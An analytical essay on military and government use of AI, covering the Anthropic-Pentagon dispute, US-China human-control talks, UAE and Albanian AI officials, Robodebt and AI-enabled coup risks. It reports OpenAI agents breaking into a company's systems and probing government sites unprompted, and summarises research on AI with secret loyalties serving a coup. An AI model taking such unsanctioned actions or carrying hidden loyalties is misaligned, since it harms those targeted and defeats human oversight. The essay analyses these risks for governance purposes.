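Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. The company accepted most military work but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets on their own.

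The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either of these things, but that the law should set the limits, not a supplier. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that software will not refuse an order during an operation.

Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic did not give way. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might carry out sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It accepted lawful use as the standard and said its contract and technical safeguards still ruled out the uses that worried Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but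 in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

The disagreement over autonomous weapons mattered even if the Pentagon had no plans to use Claude in them. No American statute bans such weapons outright, so "any lawful use" would permit using Claude in them as soon as the department changed its own rules. Anthropic's contract would have kept the limit in place despite such a change.

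In Gan's model, one careful lab has only a modest effect because the others carry on. Much of what followed Anthropic's refusal fits that model. Anthropic lost business, and the Pentagon found another supplier within hours. The refusal still had some effect, since OpenAI felt it had to explain publicly which limits it had kept. A supplier also has more power if its model is clearly the best, and a Pentagon that insists on the newest models from every leading company puts itself at a disadvantage if it excludes one for long.

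Hegseth justified the clause as part of a race, and a company that fears losing its place to a competitor will find such a demand harder to refuse. But the case doesn't show that competition with China caused the demand, since a government with no rival might also object to a company's veto.

### Faster decisions in a crisis

If AI lets an attacker plan and strike sooner, the defender has less time to check whether a warning is real, but AI can also help the defender check it. Suppose a warning is false and officers have the same chance of discovering this each minute. The table shows the chance that they still believe the warning when their time runs out.

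| Chance of discovery per minute | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 12% | 35% | 59% |
| **20%** | 1% | 11% | 33% |
| **30%** | Below 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

If AI halves the time to attack from 20 minutes to 10 and doubles the chance of discovery per minute from 10% to 20%, the danger hardly changes. If it speeds up only the attack, the danger almost triples. Speed alone therefore does not make military AI destabilising, but a race may favour faster attacks because an army can demonstrate speed in an exercise more easily than better judgment.

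Checking also works only if the AI doesn't make the same error. Rendall and colleagues warn that an adversary could manipulate the software, or break into a command system before a crisis without the owner noticing. They also cite Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed every opponent acts rationally could have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. In Payne's simulated crises, one language model used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline.

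Another project in Hegseth's strategy, called Grant, is meant to replace "static postures" of deterrence with "dynamic pressure". He does not publicly explain how this would work. If it means quickly changing the pressure on an enemy in response to data, the enemy could mistake a change for preparations to attack.

AI could threaten nuclear forces by finding submarines and mobile launchers, though James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect them. AI may help with those countermeasures by planning launcher movements, detecting intruders in command networks or controlling decoys. Rendall and colleagues also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race gives the United States and China another reason to care about an island they might fight over anyway.

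Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios for how an AI error would start a war were still lacking, and that governments should develop them "before paying a terrible price". He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people.

### Promises about human control

The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports.

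Leaders give up little by making the promise, since none wants to hand such a decision to a machine in normal times. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep it, citing the Soviet Union's Perimeter system as a precedent. A leader could also technically keep the promise while accepting whatever an AI adviser recommended.

Other talks have achieved less. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time in November 2026 and agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik mentions in *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). The governments buying these weapons have not agreed to a ban.

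### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to American press reports cited by The Wire China, the planned topics were unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open tools by non-state groups. In September, as part of trade negotiations, the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

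The agreement at Xi's state visit to Washington later that month was more formal. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China continued to refer to AI.

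According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said before the November meeting that he hoped the dialogue would help the two sides prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump had opposed limits on AI but now promised "joint guardrails", though he had told the summit that he would not accept "globalist" regulation.

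The understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is known mainly from Bessent's account. VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that need not refer to weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

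Bessent's two formulas also differ on whether a drone may choose its own target. It may not if people must take part in every military decision that involves AI. If the ban on AI acting alone covers only major operations, a drone may choose its target as long as a person ordered the attack it is part of. Both armed forces could keep their present plans under this second formula.

None of this slows the race. Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to stay at the frontier. Trump said in September that he did not want to open American AI to China. That position leaves little room for the exchange of safety methods that Rendall and colleagues recommend.

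The incident channel could be more useful than the declarations. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems and probed American government websites without anyone telling them to. If such agents entered a Chinese military network during a crisis, officers in Beijing would probably suspect the US government. American officials could quickly call to explain that a company had lost control of its software. A government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation, but the company's logs and an offer to help stop the agents would make it more credible.

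Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, a Brazilian report from the day of the Shenzhen meeting, predicted that the two sides would settle the channel's details within days. They would need to decide who answers, at what hours, and which incidents each must report. Governments can settle these routine questions without trusting each other's intentions, and each side can test the arrangement by making a call, which it can't do with a promise about human control.

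## Deployment in civil government

Several governments present their civil AI projects as world firsts and set deadlines for achieving them, even though a tax office, unlike an army, has no opponent that might defeat it by adopting AI sooner.

### The Emirates' claims to be first

The United Arab Emirates makes the most explicit claims about deploying AI in government. Abu Dhabi, its largest emirate, plans to automate every government process and deploy more than 200 AI systems by 2027, at a cost of 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion), according to the Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world’s first fully AI-native government*.

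Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi to take AI government ambitions to GITEX 2026* reports official figures of more than 100 AI uses in over 40 government bodies. The best known is a feature of the TAMM services app that renews some licences and medical appointments without a request. The state news agency, WAM, calls the feature the "world's first AI public servant" in *Department of Government Enablement records landmark year under AI-native vision* (2026). It is closer to a good reminder system than to an official, because renewing a licence on its expiry date takes little judgement.

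Abu Dhabi reports that 94.5% of TAMM's users are satisfied and that the app completes about 90% of transactions within a day. Neither figure shows how often the app makes a wrong decision, since a mistaken refusal sent within an hour still counts as a fast transaction. An official told Gulf News in *AI Everything Abu Dhabi* that people still oversee decisions where fairness or accountability matters most, but his department judges which decisions those are.

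In April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that the federal government would be the first in the world to use AI agents on a large scale. Half of its sectors and services would move to agents capable of "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

The first four agents, launched in May, were more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes tools that mostly help staff to buy goods, check tax records, answer customers and fix computer problems. By November, the target was to move to models "supported by Agentic AI", a term broad enough that it could include a clerk using a chatbot. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports a further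 target of improving the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. If 95% of decisions are already correct, accuracy can't rise by 90%, though the number of errors could fall by that much.

In April 2025, the Emirates also announced AI-assisted lawmaking, which it called a global first. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* says the system is meant to link every law to court rulings and public services, suggest amendments and speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. The government was still developing it nineteen months later, according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026). Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said humans would still make the decisions.

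Ministers can therefore overrule the software, at least formally. In September 2026 they also got a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 assistants that assess policies and draft recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). A busy minister who receives a single finished recommendation may leave a mistake uncorrected, like the people in the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues described.

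Most of the visible pressure for speed comes from inside the government. Sheikh Mohammed will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new methods. Two of the most senior offices have set themselves a target of 75% instead of 50% and give awards for their best agents, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. The Pentagon's monthly rankings create a similar incentive, and both systems can work without a foreign rival.

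### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister who would "manage and award" all of Albania's public tenders, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025). Diella was already the assistant on the government's online portal, where it had recorded 972,000 interactions by that month. The Albanian Council of Ministers gives it the title of Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but a presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, The Independent reports. Rama has said that Diella does not make final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

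A year later, it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the procurement agency said the project was in development and its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating managers at the agency that built Diella, whom they suspected of rigging tenders in return for bribes. Nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to rig them. But the case shows that an incorruptible chatbot would not be enough to prevent corruption, because people still write the specifications, choose the data and run the servers.

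### The United States, Britain and China

The larger powers are also deploying AI in their administrations, but with less emphasis on being first. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI for 2024, over twice as many as the year before. In April 2025, the White House told them to adopt AI faster. For uses that seriously affect people's rights or safety, it kept some rules, including requirements for testing before deployment, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these rules.

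Britain has published some of the most useful evaluations. In late 2024, the government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial of 1,000 licences over roughly the same period and found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Staff may have used the time for unimportant work or for checking what Copilot had written.

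In China, local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's model within weeks of its release in January 2025. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI digital employees" that edit documents, sort complaints and draft replies. Each has a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work. The district claimed that they save a lot of time, but no outsider has checked this. That October, national regulators issued guidance that treats such models as assistants to officials and discourages duplicate projects. The rush does look like a race, but among Chinese officials who wanted to be seen following national policy.

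### What being first would win

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, comes closest to claiming that the winner takes all. In May 2026, he said that early adopters would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, while slow governments risked a "widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026).

Most of the efficiency that one government gains from using AI in administration doesn't prevent other governments from making the same gains. If the United Arab Emirates halves the time it takes to audit a company, Albania's audits take no longer than before. Only one country can top a ranking, but the others keep their tax revenue and their courts, and they can still move up the following year.

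Governments can also copy each other. Gulf News' *Once his father's file-carrier, now the TAMM chief* reports that the head of TAMM quoted the British figure of 26 minutes in a speech. He might have learned more by waiting for the second British evaluation. Suppose a new system would save a ministry $10 million a year, and a failed launch would cost it $60 million. If waiting a year to watch another country's attempt lowers the chance of failure from 30% to 10%, the ministry avoids an expected $12 million in losses and gives up $10 million in savings. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms often prefer to let a rival go first for this reason. A government has even less to lose by waiting, because its rival cannot take its citizens as customers.

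Prestige is harder to share. EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, interprets Diella's appointment as an attempt by Albania, which wants to join the Union, to showcase innovation. A reputation for modern government might also attract companies that would otherwise have settled in a neighbouring country. But several governments can be first, because each can choose its own category. Abu Dhabi can be the first AI-native government, the United Arab Emirates the first country to use agents widely, and Albania the first with an AI minister.

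Some officials in charge say much the same. Ruba Al Hassan of Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement said in October 2026 that the question was whether AI could create lasting value, not "whether we can deploy AI faster", according to The National's *Abu Dhabi to upgrade Tamm app as it pursues AI-native government goal* (2026). The programme she was discussing had a 2027 deadline, so her remark is weak evidence that her department is in no hurry.

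### Depending on one supplier

The companies that sell these systems do stand to win a lasting prize. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American agencies a year's access to their models for $1, and Google asked 47 cents. Prices this low make sense if customers find it hard to leave. If rebuilding its procedures around another model would cost an agency $2 million, its supplier can charge almost $2 million more than a rival without losing the agency's business.

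Dependence on a foreign supplier can also give the supplier's government power over a state's administration. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to European software.

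Abu Dhabi is building its government cloud with Microsoft and Core42, a local company, according to the UAE Government's *AI enabled digital transformation via PPPP*. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) reports that the federal government has divided its training contracts among nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. These contracts don't prove that an agency could move a running service from one company to another. Switching off the main supplier for a day to see which services continued would be a better test.

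Competition among AI companies makes agencies less likely to become dependent on one supplier. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, other companies had similar models to sell. Dependence would be worse if one company pulled far ahead of the rest, or if agencies had given their supplier their records and working methods as well as their questions. Haste adds to the problem because an agency with a deadline has little time to write a contract that lets it switch suppliers.

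### Haste without a race

Governments have rushed automation and caused serious harm even when no other state was competing with them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 from July to December and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The scheme treated that as undeclared income unless the person could prove otherwise.

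In 2016, the government removed most of the human checks, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, and a tribunal rejected such debts from 2017. The government abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in the Federal Court. A royal commission traced the scheme largely to the search for budget savings.

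In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for inspection, and this model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. When the model gave an application a high risk score, officials received no explanation. Small mistakes on a form could force a family to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority has since recognised more than 40,000 victims, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

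Both systems were far simpler than today's language models, and much of the harm came from harsh rules and from officials who ignored warnings. Robodebt would have been unlawful even with a better model. But automation let the government apply one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before the courts stopped it, and an AI agent that carries out decisions by itself could apply such a rule faster.

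Language models have already introduced a new type of error. In 2025, ProPublica reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team set up by President Trump, had used one to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000. It valued over 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Here too, the pressure came from a domestic order, which gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts.

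### Replacing officials who could refuse

In civil government, control of the state is the prize that best fits "winner takes all". The losers would be a leader's opponents at home, and other countries need not be involved.

Leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In 1972, the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in a safe. An AI agent that audited taxes and obeyed anyone with the right password would have begun the investigations.

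*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed study of this danger. It identifies three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the whole government then adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a coup. The study is mainly about systems that match or exceed the best human experts, which no government yet has in its ministries.

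The first route could begin with ordinary office work. Suppose a benefits agency has 5,000 caseworkers who approve decisions drafted by software. Because the drafts are usually right, the agency lets the software settle simple cases alone and keeps 500 people for the difficult ones. After a few years, too few people can still do the work by hand. If the 500 went on strike, most payments would continue.

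Once every office uses the same platform, a handful of administrators can change its instructions for millions of cases at once. Previously, an unlawful instruction had to pass through hundreds of local offices, where somebody might delay it or tell a journalist. Now the leadership only needs to appoint loyal administrators and restrict who can read the instructions and logs. It can then order the agency to cut off payments in districts that voted for the opposition.

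If an order fails when anyone whose help it needs refuses, and each person decides independently, the chance that it succeeds is:

| People who must cooperate | Each complies with 95% probability | With 90% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 8% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% |
| **20** | 36% | 12% | 1% |
| **5** | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| **1** | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Real officials don't decide independently. Fear can make all of them comply, and one refusal can encourage others. A leader can also dismiss people until someone obeys. In 1973, when Nixon wanted to remove the prosecutor investigating Watergate, the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than comply, and the department's third-ranking official dismissed the prosecutor. But the departures caused a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. An AI system that obeyed would cause no outcry, and if one refused,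 its administrators might be the only people who knew.

Automated administration would make a seizure of power easier mainly if the armed forces also depended less on people. Control of benefits and tax records would not be enough for a coup if soldiers and police still refused to act against protesters. But automated administration could still help an elected leader punish opponents gradually, without any single moment that looked like a coup.

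### Whether other institutions can preserve the check

Courts and legislatures can stop a government even when its officials comply. Officials were a weak check in the Australian and Dutch cases, where many of them applied rules that colleagues had warned against. A court case ended Robodebt, and a parliamentary inquiry exposed what had happened to the Dutch parents. In Albania, an independent prosecution service is investigating the agency that built Diella, and the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who is responsible for Diella's decisions.

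But these institutions were slow. The government conceded in court more than four years after Robodebt began. A leadership using AI to entrench itself might need less time. A court's ruling also has no effect unless someone carries it out. If the only people able to change the benefits software answer to the leadership, they could ignore the ruling or claim that the change is technically difficult.

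The reply is also weaker in countries where these institutions have little independent power. The United Arab Emirates' federal assembly, for example, is advisory. In June 2026, the government put AI oversight and the running of digital government under one authority that reports to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Power there was already concentrated, so automation would remove a smaller formal check than in a democracy, but it could still remove the informal check that officials provide when they delay or object.

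Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several parts of the state access to powerful AI, so that courts, auditors and legislators can use systems as capable as the government's. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders test them for secret loyalties. Anthropic already instructs its Claude models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Running its own models would free a government from dependence on a foreign supplier, but it could also let the government avoid such limits and remove one of the few outside parties able to refuse its requests. The United Arab Emirates plans to keep at least 90% of its federal government's agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure.

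A government can restore some of the lost protection by requiring more people to approve a change. If an order needs the cooperation of five administrators, each 90% likely to comply, it succeeds 59% of the time. If ten independent people from the courts, the audit office and the opposition must also approve it, each equally likely to agree, the figure falls to 21%. These reviewers would probably be less compliant than the leader's own appointees, which would lower the figure further. Their review might delay an honest change to the benefits rules by a few weeks, but no other state would gain from the delay.
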